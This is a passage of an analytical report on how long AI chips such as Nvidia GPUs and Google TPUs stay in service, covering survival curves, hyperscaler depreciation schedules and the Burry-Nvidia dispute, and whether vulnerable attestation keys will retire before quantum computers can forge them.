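# How long AI chips stay in service, and whether they will retire before their attestation keys can be forged

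## What does it mean for an AI chip to leave service, and why does it matter for attestation?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or sold for AI work in data centers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Every AI chip eventually leaves service, because it breaks, newer chips make it uneconomic to run, or its owner or a software supplier stops supporting it. Investors care how long this takes, because the chips are expensive and their owners spread the cost over years of expected use. Service life also matters for security and AI governance. Recent AI chips hold a secret key, fixed in hardware at manufacture, that lets someone remotely check what the chip is and which firmware it runs. This check is called attestation. If the key uses an older family of cryptography, a large quantum computer could one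 day forge its signatures, making the check worthless. How much that matters depends partly on how many of these chips are still running by then.

### Chips, servers and fleets

AI chips do many simple calculations at once and read their memory very fast. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes them from gaming GPUs by their purpose, which is training and running large AI models in data centers. Amin Vahdat, who oversees AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, says a TPU is 10 to 100 times as efficient per watt as a general-purpose processor for some computations (*Surviving the AI Sprint*, a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z).

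An accelerator works only as part of a server, alongside ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Gu, Valdez and colleagues used a typical server for the security tests in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. It had two 84-core AMD processors and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. An owner who scraps such a server retires all eight GPUs at once, including any that still work. A technician can also replace a single dead GPU and keep the server in service.

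A fleet is all the AI chips that an owner, or the world, has in service at a given time. Fleets contain a mix of chip generations. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, describes Google's fleet for internal work, where several generations run side by side and their proportions shift dramatically within a few years. It matters whose fleet is being counted, because a chip that a cloud company sells second-hand leaves that company's fleet but stays in the world's fleet, with the same key inside it.

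### Three kinds of life

A chip has an accounting life, a physical life and an economic life, and people who argue about how long AI chips last often mean different ones.

Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a server's cost in its accounts. Company filings call this "useful life", but it is management's estimate, and the hardware is unaffected when that period ends. Physical life is the time until a chip fails beyond repair. Economic life is the time until running the chip earns less than it costs, including the value of the power and space it uses.

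A chip can keep making money after its accounting life ends, as these invented figures show. A company buys a chip for $30,000 and gives it an accounting life of six years, so it charges $5,000 a year against profits. After six years the chip's book value is zero, but it still works. In the seventh year a customer rents it for $4,000, and electricity, space and upkeep cost $2,500, so the company makes $1,500 from it.

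Now suppose that the data center has no spare power, and that a new chip in the same slot would earn $10,000 a year after all costs, including its purchase price. Keeping the old chip means giving up $8,500 a year. Its economic life is over, even though it still works and earns more than its electricity costs. The slot is worth counting separately because it lasts much longer than the chip. Vahdat puts the depreciation period for space and power at 25 to 40 years.

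Vahdat said in the same conversation that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs have "100 percent utilization", because customers who would prefer the latest generation take whatever they can get. These TPUs have outlasted the four to six years of use that the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, typically assume in their accounting, according to an Economist article discussed in the newsletter The Chip Letter. Others in that debate think two to three years is more realistic. But Vahdat was describing only the TPUs that remain, so we can't tell from his remark how many of the same age Google has already scrapped. Nor is a busy chip necessarily a profitable one.

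### Attrition rates and survival curves

Counting the missing chips requires the attrition rate and the survival curve. The attrition rate is the share of chips in service that leave service in a year, for any reason. The survival curve is the share of a cohort (all the chips shipped in the same year) still in service at each age.

The survival function and the hazard rate come from reliability engineering, which took them from nineteenth-century insurers. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the survival function S(t) as the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. The hazard rate is the rate at which units drop out, measured only among those that remain. The chapter is about failures, but the same mathematics works for units that leave service for any reason.

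If the rate is a constant h, the cohort shrinks in proportion to its own size, dS/dt = −hS, and the solution is

S(t) = exp(−ht).

At an attrition rate of 10% a year (h = 0.1), half the cohort is gone when exp(−0.1t) = 0.5, so t = ln 2 / 0.1, or about seven years. Here are the survivors at that rate and two others, all chosen for illustration.

| Age in years | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
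|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 15 | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 20 | 37% | 14% | 2% |

The curve has a long tail. At 10% a year, half the cohort is gone after seven years, but losing 90% takes 23 years and losing 99% takes 46. The tail hardly matters to an investor, but it is the main problem for someone who needs nearly all of the chips gone.

The attrition rate is the sum of the rates from independent causes. If 2% of chips a year break for good and another 8% become uneconomic, the total is 10%. A failure rate alone therefore gives only an upper limit on survival, and it must count only permanent failures. A GPU that crashes a job but returns to work after a reset is still in service.

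NIST describes the usual pattern of failures as a "bathtub". The failure rate starts high, falls over the first weeks or months as defective units fail, stays roughly flat for most of the product's life, and climbs again when materials wear out. The exponential formula fits only the flat stretch. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* notes that engineers rarely have enough early and late failure data to draw the full curve, so they rely on models.

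Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is one of the few large GPU installations with a complete service record. It went into service in late 2012 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Wang, Oral and colleagues report in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that GPU failures rose in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and subsided in early 2017. The main cause was a manufacturing defect. Silver sulfide formed on an unsuitable type of resistor until the circuit broke, and this happened even in idle GPUs as long as they had power.

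Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, including replacements, of which 4,220 failed. Failures clustered around an age of three and a half years, and one of the two failure types had a second, later peak. A constant failure rate would not produce this pattern, and a bathtub curve fits it poorly because the main peak came in the middle years, when that curve predicts few failures.

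Then, on August 2, 2019, the laboratory retired the whole machine, and every GPU still in it left service regardless of its condition. This appears as a sudden drop on a survival curve. The same drop occurs when owners withdraw a whole generation of chips together, and failure records would not predict it. An average of 10% of chips leaving service each year could mean that they leave steadily, or that almost none leave for nine years and then the rest are retired together. The number of chips still in service on a particular date can be very different in these two cases.

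### How attestation works

The relevant date is when somebody can forge the chips' signatures. Attestation is a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware to a remote party. A company that rents GPUs in someone else's data center can use it to check the hardware before sending confidential data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) advises customers to run such checks in addition to the data center operator's own.

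Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check one. Gu and colleagues reconstruct the process on an Nvidia H100 roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. This is the device key. It is different for every chip, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the matching public key to that one chip.
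2. When the chip starts up, it computes short fingerprints, or hashes, of its firmware and mixes them with the fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. A verifier, which is a program that the remote party runs or trusts, asks the chip for its certificates and checks the certificate chain, the series of signatures linking the device key to the manufacturer's root key. An H100's chain has five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device, two for intermediate authorities and one for Nvidia's root. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, and it asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
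4. The chip produces a report, signed with the attestation key. It has 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with approved values that Nvidia publishes. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

The verifier starts each check by generating a fresh random number, according to a developer's post in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The request includes this number, so nobody can replay an old report as a new one. Nvidia can also act as the verifier through a cloud service, as its *Architecture Overview* explains. Because Nvidia publishes few details, Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the process by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip, so the account of how work is divided inside the chip is partly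 inference.

Attestation is only as secure as the signatures it relies on. Shor's algorithm lets a large quantum computer derive secret keys from public ones for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most widely used families. An attacker who derived one chip's device key could impersonate that chip, and one who derived the key of an authority higher in the chain could issue valid-looking certificates for chips that never existed.

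If an ordinary website's key can be forged, its operator can install a new one, but a key burned into a chip's fuses may be impossible to replace in the field. Gu and colleagues call the H100's device key immutable, and the start-up code that its certificate covers is also immutable. Owners cannot simply substitute their own identity. For the separate security chips that guard some of its hardware, NVIDIA (2025) supports only the attestation certificates it provides.

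New firmware might still generate an extra key of a safer kind, if the chip's design allows it. But the manufacturer would then have to certify that the new key belongs to a genuine chip, and to check this remotely it would rely on a signature made with the old key. Once others can forge that key's signatures, someone would have to inspect the chip in person.

### The attrition hypothesis

Forged reports would embarrass a cloud provider, but they would do more damage to the arrangements some researchers propose for governing AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that trustworthy chip hardware could make rival developers and countries confident that the others are following safety rules. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed using on-chip security for operating licenses that a manufacturer or regulator renews periodically, and warned that existing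 technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against determined adversaries. A government that can forge attestations could pass off a chip running forbidden software as compliant.

Older chips that lack the features any such scheme requires need to be replaced or retrofitted, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out that this gets harder as manufacturers produce more of them. A recall would mean taking working, profitable machines from owners in many countries, some of whom would refuse.

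We call a chip vulnerable if its attestation relies only on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. The attrition hypothesis is that normal turnover will remove vulnerable chips from service before anyone can forge their keys, making a recall unnecessary.

The survival curve turns this into something one can calculate. If manufacturers ship N(c) vulnerable chips in year c, the number still in service in a later year T is

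V(T) = Σ N(c) × S(T − c),

summed over all the years in which vulnerable chips shipped. The hypothesis holds if V(T) is small enough in the year when forgery becomes possible. Because shipments are growing, the last vulnerable cohorts may be the largest, and they will also have had the least time to shrink. "Small enough" needs a number as well as a percentage: 5% of ten million chips is half a million, which is plenty for a large AI project.

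Retiring old chips does not by itself prevent forgery, because scrapping a chip does not cancel its certificate. A forger needs only a verifier that still accepts the old signatures, not a working chip. At some point verifiers would have to reject the old certificate chains, which would also lock out every honest owner whose chips depend on them. Retirement can make that step less disruptive by leaving few such owners.

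## How long do company accounts say AI servers last?

Companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. Amazon uses five or six, Meta uses 5.5 for most of its servers, and Alphabet and Oracle use six. These figures are only management's estimates, and companies have changed them often. If servers did leave service on that schedule, every AI chip installed in 2026 would be gone by the end of 2032, and the attrition hypothesis would be easy to check.

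### Straight-line depreciation

Depreciation is the part of a chip's cost that its owner counts as an expense each year. Under the straight-line method, which Microsoft uses for its property and equipment, the yearly expense is

(cost − residual value) / accounting life.

The residual value is what the company expects to get for the chip after it stops using it. The book value is the part of the chip's cost not yet charged as depreciation.

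*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) uses a chip that costs $40,000 as an illustration. We assume that the chip will be worth nothing at the end of its useful life.

| Accounting life | Yearly expense | Book value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,333 | $0 |
| 5 years | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| 6 years | $6,667 | $20,000 |

Spreading the cost over six years instead of three cuts the yearly expense in half, so reported profit is higher for the first three years and lower for the next three. The total expense is $40,000 either way. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that the method also charges as much in the sixth year as in the first, although a GPU earns most of its money early.

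Under both US and international rules, an asset's accounting life is the period over which that particular company expects to use it. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper 2026) concludes that two companies can honestly use different lives for the same hardware. A short accounting life may describe a chip whose owner expects to sell it in working order. The expected resale price, or residual value, also affects the annual charge. An owner who plans to sell the chip for $16,000 after three years records $8,000 a year in depreciation, the same as an owner who plans to scrap it after five.

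Changes to the estimate apply only going forward. Suppose a company has depreciated the $40,000 chip for two years on a five-year schedule, so its book value is $24,000, and now extends the life to six years. The company leaves the first two years as they were and spreads the remaining $24,000 over four years. The yearly expense falls from $8,000 to $6,000 in the third, fourth and fifth years, but there is also a $6,000 expense in the sixth year, when there would have been none under the old schedule.

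The benefit therefore fades. Microsoft lengthened the accounting lives of its servers in fiscal 2021, and the following year its cloud business's gross margin slipped to 70%. Microsoft reported that the margin would have risen by three percentage points excluding the effect of the change.

Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use. A GPU waiting in an unfinished data center stays in the accounts at full cost, usually under "construction in progress". Meta had $50.5 billion in that category at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026), which reproduces figures from the company's annual report. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, according to another edgar.tools page. These sums include unfinished buildings as well as hardware. A chip that waits nine months for a power connection is nine months older than its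 age in the accounts, which matters a little when counting cohorts from the year of shipment.

### How the schedules have changed

Server lives of three or four years used to be common, and Cooper finds that five or six is now the norm. The table shows how the largest companies made the change. The Amazon entries come from annual reports quoted in *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* by Hudson Labs, a financial research company, which also quotes Meta's report. Clapham (2025) quotes Oracle's in *Amazon's AI Reality Check*. Microsoft announced its change on an earnings call that CIO Dive covered. The Alphabet figures come from *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* by Elder, a Financial Times columnist, and are less exact.

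| Company | Effective | Equipment | Old life | New life | Stated reason | First-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers | 4 years | 5 years | Better hardware, software and data center designs | $3.6 billion less depreciation and a net loss $2.8 billion smaller, including the networking change |
| Amazon | January 2022 | Networking | 5 years | 6 years | Same | Included above |
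| Oracle | June 2022 | Servers | 4 years | 5 years | Company assessment | $434 million lower operating expenses |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and networking | 4 years | 6 years | More efficient operation through software, and advances in technology | $3.7 billion saving expected |
| Alphabet | 2023 | Data center equipment | 4 to 5 years | 6 years | Little detail given | About $3 billion added to earnings guidance |
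| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers | 5 years | 6 years | Same as in 2022 | $3.2 billion less depreciation, $2.5 billion more net income |
| Oracle | June 2024 | Servers and networking | 5 years | 6 years | Company assessment | $733 million lower operating expenses, $573 million more net income |
| Amazon | January 2025 | A subset of servers and networking | 6 years | 5 years | Faster technological development, especially in AI | $1.4 billion more depreciation, $1.0 billion less net income |
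| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and networking | 5 years | 5.5 years | Company assessment | $2.92 billion less depreciation, $2.59 billion more net income |

The extensions together improved first-year results by nearly $18 billion before tax, and the one reduction cost $1.4 billion. The investor Michael Burry has accused the hyperscalers of using such extensions to inflate their profits.

Companies seem to have based the six-year figure on general-purpose servers and then applied it to AI hardware. Microsoft attributed its extension to software that let it run its equipment more efficiently, according to a passage of its 2022 annual report that a user posted on the technology site Thurrott. Amazon gave similar reasons for both of its extensions. Neither company cited experience with GPUs, and in 2022 neither could have had much experience with AI servers on today's scale, because spending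 on them grew sharply afterward. At Meta, for example, yearly depreciation on servers and network assets more than doubled from $5.29 billion in 2022 to $11.34 billion in 2024, according to annual report figures that Clapham quotes.

Smaller companies have also lengthened their estimates of how long servers last. Hudson Labs lists Kyndryl, DigitalOcean and Fastly as going from five years to six, Zscaler from four to five, and Paycom from three to six. Fastly reported the effect of its change in the first quarter of 2026, more than a year after Amazon shortened its estimate. Most of these companies don't own many AI chips, so their choices are weak evidence about GPUs, but they suggest that owners of ordinary servers don't share Amazon's stated worry about the pace of technology.

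The largest companies' 2026 disclosures show no comparable change in server lives. Amazon's table of useful lives for the end of 2025 gives five to six years for servers and networking equipment, and Hudson Labs' record, which runs to the first quarter of 2026, shows no later change. Microsoft's annual report for the year ending in June 2026 gives two to six years for servers and network equipment, with no separate figure for GPUs. Microsoft also depreciates an asset over its lease term if that is shorter than its useful life, so a server on a three-year lease is depreciated over at most three years, even if the hardware could last longer.

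In July 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, announced on an earnings call that the company would extend the accounting lives of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years. The change applies to the buildings, not the servers, so one data center may now house four successive generations of six-year servers before it is fully depreciated.

### Amazon and Meta part ways

After reviewing its equipment in late 2024, Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and networking gear back to five years, starting January 1, 2025. It had used a six-year life for its servers for only a year. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon attributes the shorter lives to faster technological development, particularly in AI and machine learning.

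Amazon has not identified the machines. It expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion on equipment it already owned. For a machine up to two years old, shortening the assumed life from six years to five raises yearly depreciation by between one-thirtieth and one-eighteenth of the purchase price. If the subset consisted of such machines, Amazon had paid roughly $13 billion to $21 billion for them. Clapham puts all of Amazon's equipment, including trucks, aircraft and robots, at $185 billion, and wonders why the extra charge was so low for a company with so many servers. A narrow subset would explain at least partly why the charge was low.

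The extra depreciation then grew from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $280 million in the second, $392 million in the third and, based on the full-year total of $1.4 billion, about $500 million in the fourth. Amazon was evidently buying much more of the equipment in the subset. That fits AI servers, though it doesn't rule out other fast-growing equipment.

Amazon also decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, giving the same reason as for the shorter lives. It recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024, and expected a further $0.6 billion reduction in operating income in 2025. Accelerated depreciation works like any other change of estimate. Suppose the $40,000 chip is three years into a six-year schedule, with a book value of $20,000, and its owner decides to scrap it in six months. The owner must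 charge the whole $20,000 over those six months, instead of the $3,333 originally scheduled.

Meta announced in the same month that it was extending the useful life it assumes for servers from five years to 5.5. Its January 2025 earnings release applied the change to "certain servers and network assets", which could have excluded AI servers. The 2025 annual report, however, says the change covers "most servers and network assets", in a passage that does not distinguish AI servers from others.

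The size of the saving points the same way. For a machine of age *a*, up to four years, moving from a five-year life to 5.5 reduces the next year's expense by

cost × 0.1 / (5.5 − *a*).

The saving is 1.8% of the purchase price for a new machine, 4% for a three-year-old one and at most 6.7%, for a four-year-old one. Saving $2.92 billion would require at least $44 billion of equipment, even if every affected machine were exactly four years old. Clapham puts the servers and network assets Meta was depreciating at $68.4 billion. If the machines were all three years old, the change would have had to cover $73 billion of them, which is more than that total.

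So either the extension covered nearly everything, or some equipment had been on a schedule shorter than five years and gained more than six months. Clapham also found it curious that a six-month extension could save so much. Given the annual report's wording and the arithmetic, AI servers were probably included, but Meta has not published a breakdown that would prove it.

The contrast between the two companies is easy to overstate. Before 2025, Amazon used six years for its servers and Meta used five. Afterward, Amazon used five for the subset and Meta used 5.5 for most of its equipment, so the gap between those groups shrank from a year to six months. Rajgopal also notes that Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders. It can move an old GPU to less demanding work of its own, while Amazon needs customers willing to pay for it. Cooper sees no proof of manipulation in the difference,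 and the figures here support that view. But outsiders can infer little about the hardware from these estimates, because two of its largest owners looked at the same pace of technological change and revised their estimates in opposite directions.

### What the schedules reveal about retirement

Amazon's early-retirement charges are the best evidence in any of these accounts of servers actually being retired. They reflect a decision to take particular machines out of service, which reduced Amazon's reported profit, whereas a change in useful life from six years to five is only a revised forecast. The charges also show that an owner can stop wanting machines well before the end of their depreciation schedule.

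These machines seem to have been a small part of Amazon's fleet. The $920 million charge and the $0.6 billion expected in 2025 add up to about $1.5 billion. If the machines had half their original cost left on the books, Amazon had paid about $3 billion for them, or less than 2% of its $185 billion of equipment. They would be a larger share of its servers alone, because the $185 billion includes much else. The share would also be higher if the machines were older and had, for example, only a fifth of their cost left, since the same charge would then correspond to $7.6 billion of equipment. Amazon may also have sold some of the machines instead of scrapping them.

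Ordinary retirements are much harder to see in the accounts. Scrapping a server whose book value has already reached zero requires no write-off, so it doesn't affect profit, and neither does keeping the server in use. The accounts are therefore biased evidence of service life, because servers retired before they are fully depreciated cause an expense that management must explain, while servers kept longer cause none. The servers kept longer are the ones that matter for the attrition hypothesis.

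Clapham suggests that half or more of Amazon's servers may already be fully depreciated. This estimate is rough because it is based on a calculation that about half of Amazon's assets are less than four years old, and older servers aren't necessarily fully depreciated. A five-year-old server on a six-year schedule still has a sixth of its cost left to depreciate. Companies could settle the question by publishing the original cost of fully depreciated servers still in use.

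Even when a company records a loss, the loss may not correspond to identifiable chips. Rajgopal explains that US rules require a write-down when the cash a company expects from using and disposing of equipment falls below the equipment's book value. The test usually applies to a group of assets rather than a single chip, so an old GPU that loses money can stay on the books at its scheduled value as long as the group earns enough.

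Because companies pool GPUs with other equipment, their asset schedules also don't list GPUs separately. Meta reports one figure for servers and network assets, $98.0 billion at the end of 2025. At Alphabet, servers and network equipment make up about 60% of a broader category called technical infrastructure. Hood told investors that about two-thirds of Microsoft's spending in the quarter to June 2026 went on "short-lived assets", mainly GPUs and ordinary processors, but she didn't say how much went on each.

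As Cooper explains, international accounting rules require a company to depreciate each significant component of an asset over its own life, so an airline might use one period for an airframe and another for the parts it replaces more often. US rules do not require this, so a hyperscaler can apply one life to a whole server even if it expects to replace the GPUs before the rest. A new US standard will require Microsoft to disclose the depreciation within each main expense line from fiscal 2028, but the required categories do not separate GPUs from other hardware.

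There has also been little time to test the forecasts. Amazon's cloud business charged $2.8 billion of depreciation and amortization in the first quarter of 2024 and $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs. Most of the rise came from new assets and only a small part from shorter assumed lives, so more than half of what the business was depreciating in early 2026 had probably entered service within the previous two years. Meta's servers and network assets grew by more than 40% in 2025. The first H100s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, will not reach the end of a six-year schedule until 2028.

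Older GPUs have already passed that age. Zeoli found that the large cloud companies stopped renting out three earlier Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch. Many individual cards will have been younger, since companies keep buying a model for some time after launch.

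## Are the accounting lives of AI chips overstated?

On November 10, 2025, Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 US housing collapse, wrote on X that the hyperscalers were understating their depreciation, a practice he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to Li's CNBC article, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry accuses AI hyperscalers of artificially boosting earnings*, he estimated the understatement at about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. He estimated that by 2028 it would inflate profits by roughly 27% at Oracle and 21% at Meta. CNBC could not independently confirm the accusation.

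Burry's complaint was that companies were buying Nvidia chips "on a 2-3 yr product cycle" while assuming longer lives for them. He was making a claim about lifespan, although a product cycle is strictly the time between one model and the next. An article in the National Law Review describes the $176 billion as the effect of cutting assumed GPU lives from 4–6 years to the 2–3 years he thinks realistic. A later set of his estimates, covered in IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms*, uses 2.5 years.

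### The arithmetic behind the $176 billion

In his November post, Burry gave the total, the product cycle and the percentages for two companies. He left out the spending forecast and the exact life he had assumed, so readers could not reproduce the total from the post.

As a simplified example of how such a total arises, suppose the hyperscalers own no AI servers at the end of 2025 and then spend $100 billion on them at the start of every year. They depreciate the servers over six years, a critic thinks three is right, and old servers have no resale value.

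| Year | Expense over six years | Expense over three years | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $17 billion | $33 billion | $17 billion |
| 2027 | $33 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion |
| 2028 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| 2029 | $67 billion | $100 billion | $33 billion |
| 2030 | $83 billion | $100 billion | $17 billion |
| 2031 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $0 |

The understatement adds up to $100 billion over the first three years. For it to reach $176 billion, the companies would have to buy $176 billion of servers a year, or about $147 billion if the true life is 2.5 years.

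Those amounts are plausible. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives in November 2025 put Big Tech's planned investment for that year at $400 billion. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a McKinsey projection that about 60% of AI infrastructure spending will go to computing hardware, which would be about $240 billion. Burry's total is therefore reasonable if chips last only as long as he assumes, but it isn't evidence that they do, because the same spending with a six-year life gives an understatement of zero.

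The gap closes by 2031 because six equal annual purchases, each charged at a sixth of its cost, add up to the same yearly expense as three charged at a third. The understatement is therefore large only when spending is growing or began recently. Counting the older servers that the hyperscalers also owned would shrink the gap, because the oldest would already be fully depreciated on a three-year schedule but would still add to the expense on a six-year one.

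Other estimates vary considerably. The Economist calculated in September 2025 that three-year lives would cut the combined annual pre-tax profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion, or about 8% (cited in Roytburg, 2025, *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*). Burry's figure works out to $59 billion a year, but it covers later years, when the fleets will be larger. He later raised his estimate of Oracle's overstatement from 27% to as much as 62%, and of Meta's from 21% to 30%.

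### The case for a short life

The critics' best argument is that Nvidia's largest customers lengthened the lives they assumed for servers over roughly the same period that Nvidia sped up its releases, from a new generation of chips about every two years to one every year. Jim Morrow of the investment firm Callodine Capital told Roytburg that this made little sense, because faster progress should make hardware obsolete sooner.

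Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, goes further than Burry and puts the economic life of a GPU at one or two years. He says continued demand for H100s is not evidence against this, because a handful of companies sell computing to their users below cost and investors cover the difference. Demand would drop, he argues, if investors stopped paying, but this is hard to test while they continue to do so.

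The critics' favorite quotation comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, who said in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell came after it. The Bloomberg columnist noted that Huang was joking, but added that rents for Hopper chips and the older A100 had slumped as shortages eased. The remark has not proved literally true, since *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still shipping Hopper chips in November 2026. Nobody disputes the weaker claim that a buyer who can get either chip will pay much less for the old one.

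In Benzinga's *Michael Burry Hits Back At Critics* (2025), Burry also says that an A100 needs two to three times as much power as an H100 for the same computation. He adds that Nvidia itself rates Blackwell as 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100 for inference (running a trained model). Differences this large could lead data centers with no spare power to replace their old chips.

Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), is more worried about competition than about investors. He argues that long accounting lives act as a subsidy to the largest cloud companies and the AI developers allied with them. If chips last one to three years, depreciating them over five or six roughly halves the reported annual expense. The companies look more profitable, raise money on better terms and can charge less for AI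 services. In the three to six years before the expense catches up, business customers sign long contracts and build their systems around those services, which makes it too late for a rival with lower costs to win them over.

His example is Microsoft, which he assumes spends about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. Spreading that $40 billion over six years instead of three lowers the annual expense from about $13 billion to about $6.5 billion. Microsoft could use the difference to support low prices at its partner OpenAI.

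But the cushion is in reported profit, not cash. Microsoft pays $40 billion for the hardware whichever depreciation schedule it uses, and its cash flow statement shows the payment. The subsidy works only to the extent that investors, lenders or Microsoft's own managers go by reported profit instead. Some surely do, though Kshirsagar does not measure how many. His range of one to three years also rests partly on an unnamed Google architect's claim that heavily used GPUs fail that quickly, which needs failure records to support it. He says the central issue is not whether chips wear out faster than the accounts imply, and he invites corrections.

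### The replies

Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to Wall Street analysts in November 2025. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia wrote that A100s still ran at high utilization and kept meaningful economic value well beyond the two to three years claimed by critics. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, had already told analysts that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization today", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so six years was a generous figure. Still, A100s remained in use after two newer generations had come out, which is good evidence that a new release doesn't end the life of the previous chip.

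Nvidia's memo also cited its customers' practice of depreciating GPUs over four to six years, based on how long the hardware lasts and how much they use it. This part of the memo is weaker because Burry was disputing those same schedules. Nvidia also has an interest in persuading buyers that its chips last, while Burry, who had disclosed bets against Nvidia, had an interest in arguing that they don't.

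Burry did not deny that the old chips were busy, but replied, "Just because something is used does not mean it is profitable." He compared the chips to the old planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving and Christmas rush. In his view, such planes are marginally profitable and not worth much.

Some evidence suggests that old chips do better than that. Sherwood News quotes a report by The Information that A100-generation chips seemed to be helping Oracle's margins on GPU rental, while newer ones strained them. Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, renewed an expiring contract for three-year-old H100s at within 5% of the previous price. That is hard to reconcile with an economic life of one or two years, unless Jarc is right that the demand is artificial. Neither case is conclusive, because a chip whose cost has mostly been written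 off will show a good margin even at a low rent, and the CoreWeave renewal is only one contract. Sherwood News also cautions that later chips may not stay useful as long as the A100 has, and mentions the overheating problems that delayed Blackwell.

The research firm Alpine Macro disputed the claim that better chips make old ones uncompetitive. In a December 2025 note described in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), its analysts wrote that software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. That makes an A100 more useful to its owner, but it does less to help the chip compete with newer ones, because they get better software too.

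Alpine Macro disputed the claim that old chips have no work once developers train their models on newer ones. It replied that demand for inference was growing fast, and that a larger number of older chips can replace the latest ones for inference. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), an analysis by theCUBE Research, describes a typical GPU as training leading models for its first two years, answering users' requests in real time for the next two, and then doing batch work, where nobody is waiting for the result.

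MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground* gives an example of batch work. A video site can compute numerical fingerprints of its new videos overnight for its search and recommendation systems, and it doesn't matter whether the job ends at 3:00 or 3:40. Old A100s that the company already owns are slower than new GPUs, but they are much faster and cheaper for this job than ordinary processors.

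Alpine Macro's third point was that China would keep buying old chips, through the black market if necessary. That demand would support resale values, which matters for Burry's argument. It also counts against the attrition hypothesis, because a chip sold to China is still in service.

Burry and MBI Deep Dives also disagreed over a podcast interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he had not wanted to get stuck with a huge amount of one generation of hardware, because later generations would need different power and cooling. Burry took this as an admission that Microsoft's six-year schedule was fiction. MBI Deep Dives read it as ordinary caution about buying everything at once. That seems the more natural reading, since a company can want a mix of generations and still expect to run each for six years.

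The word "fraud" is the weakest part of Burry's case. Usvyatsky (2025) explains in *Depreciation of GPUs* that US rules treat an accounting life as an estimate that companies revise as they learn more. Calling it an error requires showing that it was unreasonable given what management knew at the time, or that the company did not follow the rules. She would rather ask why companies, which chose their longer accounting lives with ordinary servers in mind, did not revisit them as GPUs took up more of the fleet.

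### A six-year life can still flatter profits

MBI Deep Dives disagrees with Burry about how long chips are useful but accepts much of his argument about profits. Like Zeoli, it objects that equal yearly depreciation charges do not fit a GPU that earns most of its money early. Zeoli thinks this matters more than whether the chips are depreciated over three years or six.

Suppose a $40,000 chip works for six years and delivers 40% of its lifetime benefit in the first year, then 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% in the following years. These percentages are invented, but both sides describe this pattern of decline.

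| Year | Straight line over six years | Straight line over three years | In step with the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,667 | $13,333 | $16,000 |
| 2 | $6,667 | $13,333 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $6,667 | $13,333 | $6,000 |
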